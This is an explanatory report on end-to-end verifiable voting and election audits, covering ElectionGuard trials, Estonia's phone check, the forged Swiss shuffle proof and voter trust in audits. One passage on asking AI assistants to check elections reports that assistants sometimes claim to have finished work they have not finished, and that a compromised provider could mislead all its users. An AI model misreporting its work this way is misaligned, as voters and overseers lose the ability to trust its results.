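In Preston, voters in one district could choose between a scanner with ElectionGuard and the usual ballot box, and 111 used the scanner. ElectionGuard's *End-to-End Verifiability in Real-World Elections* reports that interviewers spoke to 65 of them as they left. Of those who had used the system, 73% said they planned to look up their codes and another 23% said they might. The tallies from the scanner, ElectionGuard and a hand count all agreed. Only seven people completed an online survey afterwards, and one of them could not check because of a printing problem.

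These intentions are a poor guide to what people did. *ElectionGuard in College Park City Elections in 2023* (Quesenbery, Baumeister and colleagues, 2024) reports that a smaller share of voters planned to check in College Park (43%) than in Preston, but more of them visited the website. College Park also had nearly nine times as many receipts to look up.

The College Park website recorded 52 successful lookups by people who scanned the square code on their receipts, mostly on election night or the following day. Another 100 to 400 came from people typing in the code. If each lookup was by a different person, between 16% and 47% of the 962 in-person voters checked. But the site did not identify visitors, so one person may have been counted several times for looking up the same ballot, and a single manual search may have registered as several partial ones.

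In a survey reported in *ElectionGuard 2023 Trial in College Park, Maryland* (Kropf and Mikkelsen, 2024), 32 respondents, about a quarter of those who had voted in person, tried to confirm that their ballots were counted, and 26 succeeded. The share of all in-person voters who tried was probably lower, because people who answer a survey about a city election are likely to be more engaged than other voters. Ninety percent of the respondents said they voted in every election they could. If no one else succeeded, the 26 would be less than 3% of in-person voters.

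Far fewer people completed a ballot challenge, which tests whether the machine encrypts votes correctly. About 15 respondents said they had run one, but only four went to the website to check that the opened ballot was correct. Without that last step, a challenge can't reveal that a machine is encrypting votes wrongly. If the scanner had encrypted one ballot in ten wrongly, and only those four people had completed the test, the chance that all four would have seen a correct ballot is about 66%.

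About a third of College Park's 1,468 voters did not vote in person. Officials scanned their mail ballots with the same equipment, but ElectionGuard (2023) explains that these voters could not check that their ballots were included, because they weren't there to collect a receipt.

### Estonia's phone check

Estonia has held binding elections over the Internet since 2005. In 2011 a student showed that malicious software on a voter's computer could interfere with a vote without the voter noticing. Since 2013, voters have been able to check their votes with a phone. After voting on a computer, the voter scans a QR code on the screen. The phone then downloads the encrypted vote from the election server and uses a random number in the code to work out which candidate the vote is for.

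This check reveals more than a code on a public list because it shows the voter the candidate's name, which a vote buyer could also see. Estonia limits this risk by allowing the check only for a short time after voting and by letting people vote again, online or on paper, to replace the earlier vote.

About 3% of Estonia's online voters used the phone check in 2013, and the share has mostly been between 4% and 6% since. That is close to the rate in Takoma Park, although Estonians have had many elections to get used to the option. More than 300,000 people voted online in the March 2023 parliamentary election, so even this small share meant many thousands of checks. No check is publicly known to have exposed a vote altered by an attacker.

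The cryptographer Olivier Pereira found a way around the version of the check that Estonia used in 2017 and 2019. Malicious voting software could get the voter to sign two ballots, for instance by pretending that the first attempt had failed. The second ballot, which replaces the first, would name a different candidate, but the software would display the QR code for the first. The voter's phone would then show the right name for a vote that no longer counted.

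### How many checks are enough?

If 2% of voters check their receipts, each altered vote has a 98% chance of going unchecked. For 100 altered votes, the chance that all of them go unchecked is 0.98 to the power 100, or about 13%. If 5% of voters check, the chance falls to about 0.6%. The table gives the chance that nobody notices for other checking rates and numbers of altered votes, assuming that voters decide independently whether to check and that everyone who checks an altered vote sees the problem.

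| Altered votes | 1% of voters check | 2% check | 5% check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.8% | under 0.01% |
| 500 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The chance of detecting altered votes depends on the expected number of them that somebody checks. If 100 votes are altered and 2% of voters check, that number is two. When it reaches three, the chance that nobody notices is about 5%.

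The size of the electorate affects this calculation only through the number of votes a cheat has to alter. If a million people vote and the winner leads by one percentage point, or 10,000 votes, reversing the result means switching just over 5,000 votes. Even if only one voter in a thousand checks, the chance that nobody notices is below 1%. In a town where 1,000 people vote and the lead is again one point, switching six votes is enough. Even if a quarter of the voters check, there is about an 18% chance that nobody notices.

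Receipts therefore offer the weakest protection in small elections, which is where Americans have tried them. Carback and colleagues concluded that the 66 timely checks in Takoma Park would very probably have exposed any fraud large enough to change the outcome. The mayor's race supports this. The winner led by 1,000 votes to 664, so a cheat would have had to switch 169 votes, and 66 random checks would have had about a one in 1,000 chance of missing them all. The Ward 6 council race was less secure. The winner led by 138 to 61, so switching 39 votes would have reversed the result. If voters there checked at the same rate as in the rest of the city, the receipt checks would have missed about one such fraud in five, though the hand count would still have caught it.

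### Who checks, and whose votes a cheat would choose

A cheat who can guess which voters will check is much more likely to escape notice. Suppose half the electorate checks at a rate of 9% and the other half at 1%, for an overall rate of 5%. Someone who alters 100 votes at random has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice, but the chance rises to 37% if all 100 votes come from the second group.

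Mail ballots without receipts are the easiest target for a cheat. In College Park, receipts could not have exposed changes made only to those ballots, however many in-person voters checked theirs. Only the paper ballots could have. Receipts that voters throw away also help a cheat, because nobody is likely to look them up. The Preston organisers gave people a small booklet with a pocket for the code and an "I Voted" sticker, and hardly any were thrown away.

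A dishonest operator of the lookup website could record which codes people looked up, leave those votes alone and alter others afterwards. Carback and colleagues warn of this, and also that voters who look up only their own codes may be seeing a different list from the one auditors see. Adida and Zagórski compared copies of the list in Takoma Park, but Carback and colleagues did not know how many other people had done so.

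One College Park voter had a similar worry and asked Kropf and Mikkelsen, "why do I trust the webpage even if I trust the math?" A green tick on a web page proves very little on its own. It is useful if other people have saved the list before the count and check the tally from the same copy. Such checks were possible in College Park, where the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, ran its own program to check the published record.

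Checks can also fail together. If an attacker controls both the voting program and the checking program, everyone who checks will see a false confirmation, so the number of people who check makes no difference. The same is true of Pereira's attack in Estonia, in which the checking program works properly but checks the wrong ballot. The percentages in the table don't account for such cases.

### Errors a voter cannot prove

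The arithmetic also holds only if one person noticing a problem is enough. In practice, officials have to believe that person, and voters also complain in honest elections.

In Fulton, a poll worker stopped every voter between the printer and the ballot box and asked them to read the printed ballot. Wisconsin Election Integrity's *The Election Guard we need isn't one that Microsoft can provide*, an essay by a campaigner who observed the election, reports that four of the 398 voters found wrong votes on their ballots. Each time, the voter and the poll worker assumed the voter had touched the wrong name. They were probably right, but nobody tried to rule out a fault in the machine. Officials recorded four challenged ballots that day, so these may be the same four.

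Opening those ballots could not have settled the question, because the printer and the encryption software both took the vote from a smart card written by the touch-screen machine. If that machine had misread a touch, the paper and the encrypted vote would have recorded the same wrong vote, and the voter's memory would have been the only evidence of the error.

The essay suggests treating such reports as a factory treats faulty parts. Officials would record each one, set a limit before election day, and take a machine out of service when it exceeds that limit. This is sensible, because one report per hundred voters might be normal, while ten would be hard to explain. It would also make complaints that prove nothing individually useful as a group. But a careful attacker would keep the number of complaints below the limit.

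College Park's figures suggest that ordinary lookup failures could hide an attack. Six of the 32 survey respondents who tried to look up their ballots failed. If 200 voters had checked and failed at that rate, about 38 would have had trouble even if no ballots were missing. Deleting 20 ballots at random would have affected about four of those 200 voters, raising the number of failures to perhaps 41 or 42. The chance that at least one checker's ballot would have been missing is over 99%, but officials might easily have blamed a mistyped code. Helping voters retry failed lookups would probably separate most typing errors from missing ballots.

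Some complaints come with proof, such as a signed receipt for a ballot that is missing from the list, or a Scantegrity code that the voter was unlikely to have guessed. In Takoma Park, a programming error raised the chance of guessing a code from the intended one in 1,000 to about one in 360. The team discovered the error after printing had begun, when it was too late to fix. Even so, lucky guesses could not have explained a large number of complaints backed by codes.

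Proof of an error helps only if someone has to act on it. Wisconsin Election Integrity says no law in the state requires clerks to take voters' reports seriously, and that citizens who had documented miscounts were ignored. The group expects officials to release the election files only after certifying the result, when it is too late to correct. Takoma Park handled this better by publishing the codes on election night, setting a deadline for complaints and arranging the outside audits beforehand.

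### The Swiss proof that could be forged

Voters who check their receipts still rely on a proof that officials counted the encrypted votes correctly. In 2019 Swiss Post was preparing a new online voting system built by the Spanish company Scytl. It published the source code and invited outsiders to attack the system. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague read the code and found that someone running the system could forge the proof that the encrypted ballots had been shuffled honestly.

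The proof required an operator to commit to secret values before answering questions about them. A small example shows what went wrong, again using only remainders after dividing by 23. The system publishes two numbers, 2 and 8. To commit to a value, the operator raises 8 to the power of that value, raises 2 to the power of a random number, and multiplies the results. If the value is 1 and the random number is 4, this gives 8 × 16 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. The operator publishes 13 and should then be unable to change the value.

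But an operator who knows that 8 is 2 to the power 3 can cheat. They can claim that the value was 2 and the random number was 1, because 8 squared times 2 is also 128, so the published 13 matches both pairs of numbers. The numbers in a real system are much larger, and nobody could find the power that links the two published numbers by trial and error. But the Swiss software let the operator generate those two numbers from secret powers, so the operator could know the link from the start.

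An operator could have used this to replace votes during the shuffle and still produce a proof that passed. Lewis, Pereira and Teague demonstrated this by making a false proof. The fix was to compute the numbers by hashing a public text, so that nobody could choose them. Election auditors roll dice in public for much the same reason.

Swiss Post replied, correctly, that an attacker would have needed control of its computers and help from insiders, but the proof was supposed to protect the election against exactly that kind of attack. Later in March the three researchers showed that the proof of correct decryption could also be forged, which would have let an attacker turn valid votes into nonsense.

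The flawed shuffle proof was in a version that Switzerland had not yet used in a real vote. Reviewers then found a separate fault in the check that individual voters made. This fault affected the older version, which four cantons were using, and Swiss Post withdrew that version before the May 2019 vote. Online voting trials resumed in 2023 with a revised system. New South Wales, Australia, was using Scytl software in a March 2019 election when its electoral commission confirmed that the software had the shuffle flaw too.

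Adding more verification programs would not have exposed the Swiss flaw, because every program that followed the specification would have accepted the forged proof. Finding it took people who could read the code and ask where the numbers came from. Publishing the code allowed three specialists whom Swiss Post had not chosen to do this. That is a better argument for publication than the German judges considered in 2009, although most citizens still couldn't read the code.

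### The lost key

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not read the result of its election because one of the three key shares had been lost, although the mathematics was sound. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement, which calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

The encrypted votes still existed, and members could presumably still find their own, but confirming that a ballot was on the list was of little use when nobody could count it. The election had no paper ballots to count instead, so the members had to vote again.

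The rerun was much less likely to fail in this way because any two trustees could decrypt the total. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing their share, the chance of losing the result is about 3% when all three shares are needed and about 0.03% when two are enough.

Takoma Park had made this choice sixteen years earlier. It had four trustees, all local election officials, and any two could produce the result. The organisers required only two because they thought some trustees might forget their passwords or fall ill, and they told the trustees that two of them could collude to learn which codes stood for which candidates. If too few trustees had been available, officials could have counted the paper ballots. In Preston, the two trustees kept their keys on separate computers in safes that opened with their fingerprints. Each safe also held a backup on a memory stick.

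Trustees can also lack independence in practice. In the ElectionGuard elections, they mostly followed the organisers' instructions, using software and computers that the organisers supplied. This gave the organisers a chance to read the votes the trustees were meant to keep secret.

### The dispute over internet voting

Advocates of voting by phone now answer critics by pointing to receipts and proofs. Free & Fair, a US election software company, has released VoteSecure, an open-source set of cryptographic rules and software for online voting. The Mobile Voting Foundation, which campaigns for voting by phone, paid for the work. Other companies could build VoteSecure into a voting app, but it does not provide the app itself, identity checks or the program that works out who won.

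A voter using such an app could check the encrypted ballot on a second device before casting it, then use a tracking code to find it in the public record. Trustees would shuffle and decrypt the ballots and publish proofs. Kiniry and Zimmerman, who lead the work at Free & Fair, say voters' checks are voluntary and "their protection depends on voters performing them". Outside researchers found three problems in the first releases, and the company has since fixed them. No public election has used VoteSecure.

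Kiniry and Zimmerman argue that governments already use remote voting and will probably use more of it. Some American military and overseas voters return their ballots by email or fax, depending on their state. A system with public proofs would be an improvement for those who use email, which gives them no comparable way to confirm that their ballot arrived unaltered and was counted. An open design that outsiders can test is also better than each company inventing its own.

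Andrew Appel and other computer scientists argued in early 2026 that no known technology, including systems like VoteSecure, makes internet voting secure enough for public elections. Their main worry is that voters' phones and computers may carry malicious software, and that an attacker in another country could reach a very large number of these devices at once. Few voters use a second device to check their votes, and, as with ballot-marking devices, those who find a wrong vote may be unable to prove it. In 2018 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, also recommended against returning marked ballots over the internet.

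If 5% of 300,000 online voters in Estonia check their votes, an attacker who altered 1,000 votes at random would almost certainly be noticed. But malicious software on a voter's own device doesn't have to choose at random. It might learn from past elections whether that person checks, and it can try tricks like the one Pereira found.

The critics have a stronger case about what happens after someone finds an error. In Takoma Park and Fulton, officials could count paper ballots that voters had marked or read. VoteSecure passes on decrypted ballots that a company could print, but no voter would have seen the printouts, so counting them would only repeat what the system had recorded. Such a system would be at best weakly software-independent in Rivest's sense, so the only remedy for a wrong result would be another election.

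A small, closely managed group can accept that more easily. After the November 2020 election, Democrats in the US House used ElectionGuard to choose some of their leaders remotely because of the pandemic. They voted on phones that the House managed centrally, and the organisers could teach each member how to check. Members also had a separate channel to confirm that their votes had arrived. If something had gone wrong, a few hundred people could have voted again.

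## Can a person without expert knowledge make these checks?

Organisers can teach a few hundred members of Congress how to check a vote, but most voters in a national election have no teacher. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) said that all voters should be able to check the essential steps without expert knowledge. It did not apply this to every official act, such as the work a returning officer does before a committee confirms the result in public. The judges also accepted weaker public checking of postal votes, because postal voting lets more people take part.

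### What someone can check unaided

| Step | What anyone can do | What takes software or expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Audit: choosing the sample | Watch the dice and write down the digits | Computing the list of ballots from the seed |
| Audit: reading ballots | Read each ballot and keep a tally | Nothing |
| Audit: comparing with the machines | Compare the hand count with the published tally | Computing the hash to confirm that nobody changed the file |
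| Audit: deciding to stop | Repeat the arithmetic, if the rule is simple | Judging whether the rule is right |
| Receipts: casting a vote | Read the printed ballot, if there is one | Knowing what the encrypted vote holds |
| Receipts: ballot challenge | Tell the machine to open a ballot | Repeating the encryption |
| Receipts: finding the ballot | Match the code to the public list | Knowing that everyone sees the same list |
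| Receipts: adding up the votes | Nothing | Multiplying the encrypted votes and checking the proofs |

The main task in a risk-limiting audit is to look at a ballot and say whom it is for, which anyone who can read can do. Officials could even throw dice to choose the ballots, instead of using software to turn the seed into a list. In an election with ten million ballots, one throw of seven ten-sided dice picks a ballot from the manifest. At one throw a minute, drawing the 62 ballots for a comparison audit at a 10-point margin would take about an hour, and drawing the 3,800 ballots for a polling audit at a 4-point margin would take more than 60 hours.

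The stopping rule is harder to judge. With BRAVO, anyone with a calculator can repeat the multiplications by 1.1 and 0.9, but understanding why the audit can stop at 20 requires following the argument about gamblers and fair bets. The simplest comparison audit is more intuitive. If 5% of the machine's records were wrong, 60 random ballots should include about three with wrong records, so finding none is reassuring. The rules for auditing whole batches or ranked elections are too difficult for most observers.

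An observer who can't follow the statistics has to trust that the auditors stopped at the right moment. A full count of the paper ballots would need no statistics, but an observer can't order one. The German judges approved of paper records because people could recount them, but did not discuss samples, so it is unclear whether a sample would satisfy them.

End-to-end verifiable voting is harder for a non-expert to check than a risk-limiting audit. Anyone can find a code on a list, but getting from the list to the total involves numbers with more than 1,200 digits, so nobody can check the result by hand. Determining the result is one of the two steps that mattered most to the judges. A system like the one in Takoma Park could still pass their test, because its voters marked paper ballots that people could count.

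### What happened when people tried

In a laboratory study in Houston, researchers asked 37 adults to vote with three end-to-end systems and then check their votes. The systems were Helios, which the cryptographers' association uses for online voting, Scantegrity II, and Prêt à Voter. Prêt à Voter uses paper ballots that list the candidates in a random order. The voter marks a choice, tears off and shreds the list of names, and scans the rest.

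Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues report in *From Error to Error* that participants failed to cast a vote 42% of the time and failed to verify one 53% of the time. With Helios, people most often failed to cast a vote because they encrypted their ballots but didn't log in to submit them. Many who failed to cast a vote thought they had, so in a real election they would not have asked for help.

The ballot had 27 contests, so a Scantegrity voter who wanted to check everything had to copy 27 codes. Nine people tried and one got them all right. The nine rated their own computer skills at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and the researchers had told them beforehand that they would have to verify their votes.

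The study probably overstates the trouble voters would have in practice. The researchers had to build their own versions of Prêt à Voter and Scantegrity from published descriptions, and they used a much longer ballot than Takoma Park's. Voters in the four small American elections reported few difficulties. Researchers have since found that a newer design, STAR-Vote, is easier to use than all three systems.

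Designers have also simplified Helios, which originally required voters to write down a 43-character code and compare it by eye. One redesign cut the steps of a ballot challenge from 15 to 7. Most of the 34 testers succeeded, though they still found it tedious. In *Helios Verification*, Neumann, Olembo and colleagues then let voters copy the code and search for it in their web browser. After receiving instructions, 38 of 44 people did this successfully.

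People can follow the steps without knowing what they are for. *Voter Perception of Cast-as-Intended Verifiability in the Estonian I-Vote Protocol* (Hilt, Sein and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 13 Estonians who had voted online. Each watched a five-minute video of the phone check and was then asked what it was for. Nobody mentioned its main purpose, which is to reveal whether the voter's computer has changed the vote. Given a list of possible answers, 12 picked the right one, but four of those also thought the check showed that officials had tallied the vote correctly.

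The interviewers also asked what people would think if the phone showed a different candidate from the one they had chosen. Eight of the 13 said they would suspect a technical fault, and eight said they would doubt themselves. Such a voter might well try again and tell nobody, so an attack that the check had detected would go unreported. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a country, but only two of them had ever tried the check, which Estonia has offered since 2013. One of the two scanned the code with the wrong app, so the check failed.

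### What election experts expect

Haney and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed 33 experts between March and June 2024 to learn whether end-to-end systems had a future in American polling stations. Nine were experts in cybersecurity, nine in running elections, eight in accessibility and seven in usability. The interviews lasted about 48 minutes on average. They began with general questions about trust in elections, and the researchers later asked the experts to describe an end-to-end system in their own words.

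Thirty of the election experts tried to describe the system. Twenty-two gave a reasonable description, though the researchers set a low bar and accepted any answer that included one of the three checks. Five others mixed correct statements with errors. Four experts wrongly thought the system would reveal how people had voted. The experts who reported their experience had worked on elections for more than 23 years on average, so ordinary voters would presumably be more confused.

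Six of the nine cybersecurity experts had doubts about the value of these systems. The usability experts were mostly negative, and the other two groups were divided.

Supporters said that officials should give voters evidence instead of asking for their trust. One liked that both laypeople and very capable outsiders could test the system. Critics answered that most people will never understand the mathematics. Someone who distrusts voting computers is unlikely to be reassured by a check done on another computer, which one expert called "checking technology with technology". Another described a voter who wants to see their ballot in the box but gets a string of codes.

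Two experts compared these systems to aeroplanes, which people board without knowing what makes them safe. Haney and colleagues doubt the comparison, because passengers at least know what an aeroplane does. A more basic difference is that passengers can see that planes land, while voters can't see whether an election produced the right winner.

Other experts thought that voters need to know only what a check establishes, not the mathematics behind it. This seems right, although the Estonian interviews suggest that even the purpose of a check is hard to explain. Haney and colleagues have no direct evidence of what voters need to know, since they interviewed neither voters nor serving election officials.

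### Choosing someone else to check

The main reply to this is that voters don't have to do the mathematics themselves, because they can choose whose checking program to believe. Some experts imagined that universities, news organisations and political parties would each publish their own verdict, and voters would consult the one they trusted most.

Neumann and colleagues worked out how this might look in Helios. In one version, a voter who wants to test the encryption chooses a checker from a page showing the logos of six German institutions. An earlier survey had found that people trusted these institutions, though none had agreed to take part. In another version, meant for people who would never check anything, each institution runs its own voting website and makes sure that every vote cast there reaches the public list. A dishonest website could alter only the votes of the people who chose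 it.

If a voter chooses an institution's website, the institution's software handles the vote before encrypting it, so a dishonest institution might find out how that person voted. The website also can't help someone whose own computer is infected. Checking the tally is much easier to delegate because it uses only public data.

The objection is that a layperson who relies on a checker has only moved their trust from the officials to the checker. Moser and colleagues define verifiability by listing who has to be honest for the checks to work, and they always assume that the auditor is honest. That assumption is harmless for someone who does the auditing, but everyone else has to trust another person. An outside checker working from the published record of the actual election avoids the timing problem that the German judges saw in official testing, but the checker's work is just as hard for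 a layperson to evaluate.

An admission that the count was right is much more convincing from the losing party than from the winners, because the losers have a strong reason to look for errors. But they also have a reason to announce errors that don't exist. One expert worried that a single report of a small fault, true or false, could make a sound election look completely compromised.

Open data is the best protection against false alarms, because rival checkers can look at the entry that supposedly fails a check. If only one approved body can see the record, the public can't tell whether that body checked it carefully.

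Several checkers are better than one only if they can fail independently. Suppose each of three programs has a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If all three rely on the same faulty piece of code, that chance is still 10%. Every program that follows a specification would miss a flaw in it, like the one in the Swiss shuffle proof.

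Voters can judge some of this without reading any code. They can ask who wrote each program, who paid for it and whether the programs share components, and they can see whether the checkers disagree. This gives them much better grounds for trust than German voters had in 2005, but they still have to trust experts.

### Asking an AI assistant

Instead of relying on institutions, a voter could also ask an AI assistant to check the election. A program that checks an ElectionGuard tally is meant to be simple enough for a beginner to write, and current assistants can easily write one. The assistant could then download the public record, run the program and explain the result. It could also recompute an audit's sample from the seed, or explain the stopping rule as many times as the voter liked. This would remove much of the effort that puts people off.

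The voter still couldn't tell whether the program was correct or whether the assistant had run it on the whole record, and assistants sometimes report finishing work that they haven't finished. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so if a million voters asked assistants from three companies, the election would have had closer to three independent checks than a million. A company with a stake in the result, or an attacker who had broken into its systems, could mislead all its users at once.

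An assistant is therefore more useful for finding errors than for ruling them out. Other people can test a ballot if the assistant reports that its proof fails, but a voter who is told that everything is fine has to trust the assistant. A voter can partly address this by asking assistants from competing companies for a number they must calculate along the way, such as the encrypted total. If both produce the same 1,200 digits, they have probably both multiplied the votes on the list. Comparing the numbers takes patience but no expertise. However, a match doesn't show that either assistant checked the proofs. Also, a company that sees its users' requests would learn which voters check their receipts.

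### Software-free verification

In *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (March 2026), Alon Gat tries to remove the need for any such trust. Gat calls a voting system software-free verifiable if people can check their own votes and the total in a reasonable time, even if all the software they use is malicious. A system that relies on an AI assistant for these checks can't meet that definition, since the assistant is software. Gat's scheme replaces encryption with random numbers and a list that people can read.

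In the booth, a transparent machine like those used in lotteries draws a number from numbered balls. The balls stay visible while the voter chooses a candidate on a touch screen. The voting machine then marks an ordinary paper ballot and prints a receipt with one line per candidate. The chosen candidate's line shows the number just drawn, and each other candidate's line shows the number of an earlier voter who chose that candidate. If a voter draws 4817 and votes for Bob, the receipt might look like this, without the last column.

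| Candidate | Number | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2093 | An earlier voter for Alice |
| Bob | 4817 | The balls in front of the voter |
| Carol | 7756 | An earlier voter for Carol |

The voter checks that the number beside Bob matches the balls and that the paper ballot is marked for Bob, then puts the ballot in a sealed box. If something is wrong, they can cancel the vote and repeat it in front of a poll worker. Someone who sees only the receipt can't tell which of the three numbers was new and which were borrowed. Poll workers cast one vote for each candidate before opening time so that even the first voter's receipt has borrowed numbers, and officials subtract these votes at the end.

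After the election, officials publish every number with its candidate. People can search the file by computer or check it on paper. Officials divide the votes into clusters of about 5,000, each covering several polling stations that are far apart. Within a cluster, they group the list by candidate and number the lines from 1. If Bob's votes run from line 2,611 to line 4,870 and 20 of them are the poll workers' votes, he has 4,870 − 2,611 + 1 − 20 = 2,240 votes. The voter checks that no line numbers are missing and finds the number 4817 in Bob's part of the list.

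Officials then add clusters together in groups of ten, and combine those groups in tens again. With ten million votes there would be 2,000 clusters, 200 groups and 20 larger groups. To follow their own cluster up to the national result, a voter would add 10 numbers, then another 10, then 20, for each candidate. The cluster's list would fill about 100 pages at 50 lines a page. Each person checks only one path, so some people in every cluster would have to check theirs.

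The balls prevent a fraud that pseudonyms had allowed, in which two like-minded voters get the same pseudonym and officials use the spare line for a false vote. Software can't control which numbers the balls show. Even if someone rigged the balls, they would have to guess how each voter would vote, and wrong guesses would leave the same number beside two different candidates. With 12-digit numbers and ten million voters, about 50 numbers should repeat by chance. Gat estimates that a cheat could hide about 20 more repeats. If nine guesses in ten were right, that would allow about 180 stolen votes.

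Gat also considers an attacker who controls every computer and phone in the country and shows different people different lists. One candidate has really won by 51% to 49%, and the attacker switches 200,000 of the ten million votes, including 100,000 that they know nobody will check. If 1,000 of the real winner's voters check a printed list, about 20 of them should find their votes changed. But the attacker could reverse the result by switching only 100,001 votes, and only one of those would need to be a vote that somebody might check.

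Paper ballots close that gap, because Gat's scheme includes a risk-limiting audit and an attacker who reported such a narrow win would force the auditors to count almost all of them. The scheme therefore still depends on a sample, and the statistics behind it, when the cheating is clever enough.

### What it gives up

The scheme offers weaker protection against coercion than a cryptographic receipt, and Gat accepts this in exchange for simplicity. Anyone with access to the voting machines' data can tell which number on a receipt was new, and therefore how its owner voted. People who collect many receipts can also learn something about how others voted, because a number that appears on several receipts can be the real vote on only one. For example, if a husband finds his own number beside Alice on his wife's receipt, he knows she didn't vote for Alice. Drawing decoys from distant polling stations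 makes such matches less likely.

Voters also see their number before they choose, so someone can order them to base their vote on it. Suppose only Alice and Bob are standing, and a gang in Bob's stronghold orders people to vote for Alice if their number is even and for Bob if it is odd. If people obeyed, the vote there would split about equally and Bob would lose his lead. Someone who draws an even number and votes for Bob anyway has an even number beside Bob's name. About half the time, the decoy beside Alice's name will be odd, so neither line will fit the order and the gang will know that the voter disobeyed. An earlier scheme, Bingo Voting, prevents this by having people choose before the draw, but software that already knows the vote can tell when it is safe to cheat.

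Gat argues that large vote-buying operations become public, so officials can respond, if necessary by returning to hand-marked ballots. Postal votes and phones in the booth already let people prove how they voted. Gat's point about organised fraud is fair, but it does little for someone whose family demands to see the receipt. Gat's scheme comes closer than the cryptographic ones to the German judges' aim of checks that citizens can make themselves, but it protects ballot secrecy less well.

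Gat expects far more people to check their votes with this receipt than with cryptographic receipts, but reports no test with voters. Voters don't have to copy anything by hand, which was a problem in Houston. The receipt works best on a ballot with a single contest. On the Houston ballot, which had 27 contests, voters would have to find their number beside the right name 27 times before leaving the booth.

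## Does a public check make people trust the result?

A check can leave people more or less confident in a result than the evidence justifies. The strength of the evidence depends on things like how officials drew the sample and stored the ballots, while people's confidence depends on what they hear about the check, who tells them, and whether their candidate won.

Georgia's 2020 audit shows how a check can reassure people more than it should. Officials counted every presidential ballot by hand and announced that the count confirmed Joe Biden's win. Ben Adida, whose organisation VotingWorks ran the audit software, said the audit should increase voters' confidence. Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, compared the counters' tally sheets from Fulton County with the published totals and found that the totals left out at least eleven sheets. Those sheets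 recorded more than 3,900 votes, in a state that Biden won by fewer than 12,000. Stark saw no sign of widespread fraud, and including the missing sheets would have added 706 votes to Biden's lead. But officials had announced their conclusion without making this simple comparison, and Stark calls this kind of reassurance "security theater".

Good evidence can also fail to reassure people. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) uses audits from across the country. Yet in a national survey cited in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026), 64% of Republicans lacked confidence in the fairness of that election, compared with 11% of Democrats.

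Voters' trust in the result seems to depend more on whether their candidate won than on any check. In September 2024, Gallup found that 28% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats were confident that officials would count the presidential votes accurately. After Donald Trump won, AP-NORC's *Most are confident votes were counted accurately in the 2024 presidential election* (2025) found that about six in ten people in each party thought the national count had been accurate. The polls asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. According to States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters’ Confidence in Elections*, Republican leaders stopped casting doubt on the election after Trump won, which probably affected what voters believed.

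### Learning how few ballots the auditors read

A risk-limiting audit may reassure people less when they learn how small its sample is. *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann, 2021) reports an online survey of 105 US residents in March 2021. Participants read about an imaginary election with about three million votes and a winning margin of up to 20 points. They learned that officials would check a sample of ballots by hand and said whether this would strengthen their confidence in the result. They then learned the number of ballots in the sample, which ranged from 51 to 2,372 depending on the margin, and answered again.

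| Participants | Audit would strengthen confidence, before seeing the number | After seeing the number |
|---|---|---|
| All (105) | 70% | 44% |
| Democrats (50) | 66% | 50% |
| Republicans (23) | 87% | 39% |
| Independents (21) | 67% | 38% |

A third of the participants went from a positive answer to a negative one. Nearly all who ended up negative said the sample was too small. Republicans changed their minds most, but there were only 23 of them, and the party differences after people saw the number could be due to chance.

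Before telling participants how many ballots the audit required, the researchers asked them for the minimum number the auditors should read. Of the 83 people who gave a usable answer, half wanted at least 6.9%, or roughly 200,000 ballots. Twelve wanted a full recount, and only five chose a number as low as the audit required.

The study doesn't show that people trusted the election less than they would have without an audit. Participants were asked whether the audit would strengthen their confidence, so someone who answered no may have felt the same as before. The study also had no comparison group that saw a larger sample or answered the same question twice without seeing a number. People had just asked for 200,000 ballots, so they were bound to find a few hundred disappointing.

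The description of the audit was also inaccurate. Participants read that the auditors were 99% certain the outcome was correct, a misreading of a risk limit that Lindeman and Stark warn against. This made the audit sound more conclusive than it was, but many people still found it unconvincing.

### Why a sound sample looks too small

The number of voters hardly affects how many ballots auditors need to read, but people tend to judge a sample by its share of the whole. In experiments reported in *The role of sample size in sample evaluation* (1979), participants expected larger samples to be more accurate but seemed to judge size relative to the population. Some would even accept a smaller, less accurate sample if it made up a larger share of the population.

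A poll of 500 people in a country of five million will usually be within about four points of the truth. A poll of 100 people in a town of 1,000 will usually be within only about nine, even though it reaches 10% of the population and the national poll reaches 0.01%.

Dalela and colleagues calculated that auditors could have confirmed the winner of Kenya's 2017 presidential election, at a 1% risk limit, by comparing 166 ballots with their records if they found no errors. More than 15 million people had voted, so the auditors would have checked about one ballot in 94,000. A voter learns almost nothing from such a sample about whether their own ballot was counted correctly, which may be another reason why these samples disappoint people.

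Some participants raised a better objection, that officials might not draw the sample honestly. A larger sample wouldn't prevent this, but it usually involves more places and more people, any of whom could notice something wrong. Rolling dice in public addresses this worry more directly, but the survey didn't mention dice.

### What people want from an audit

In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) tested which features of an audit affect voter confidence, in experiments with 2,000 Americans recruited by the polling company YouGov. In one experiment, all participants read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. Some also read that audits had not changed the outcome, and some of these also read that one state's audit had found a difference of 0.02% or 1% in the vote count.

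Telling people only that audits had taken place made no measurable difference. Adding either discrepancy raised confidence that the right candidate had won. The increase was about 0.06, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. Neither discrepancy reliably raised confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended. People may find an audit more believable when it comes with a specific figure, but the evidence is weak because only two of the nine comparisons showed a reliable effect.

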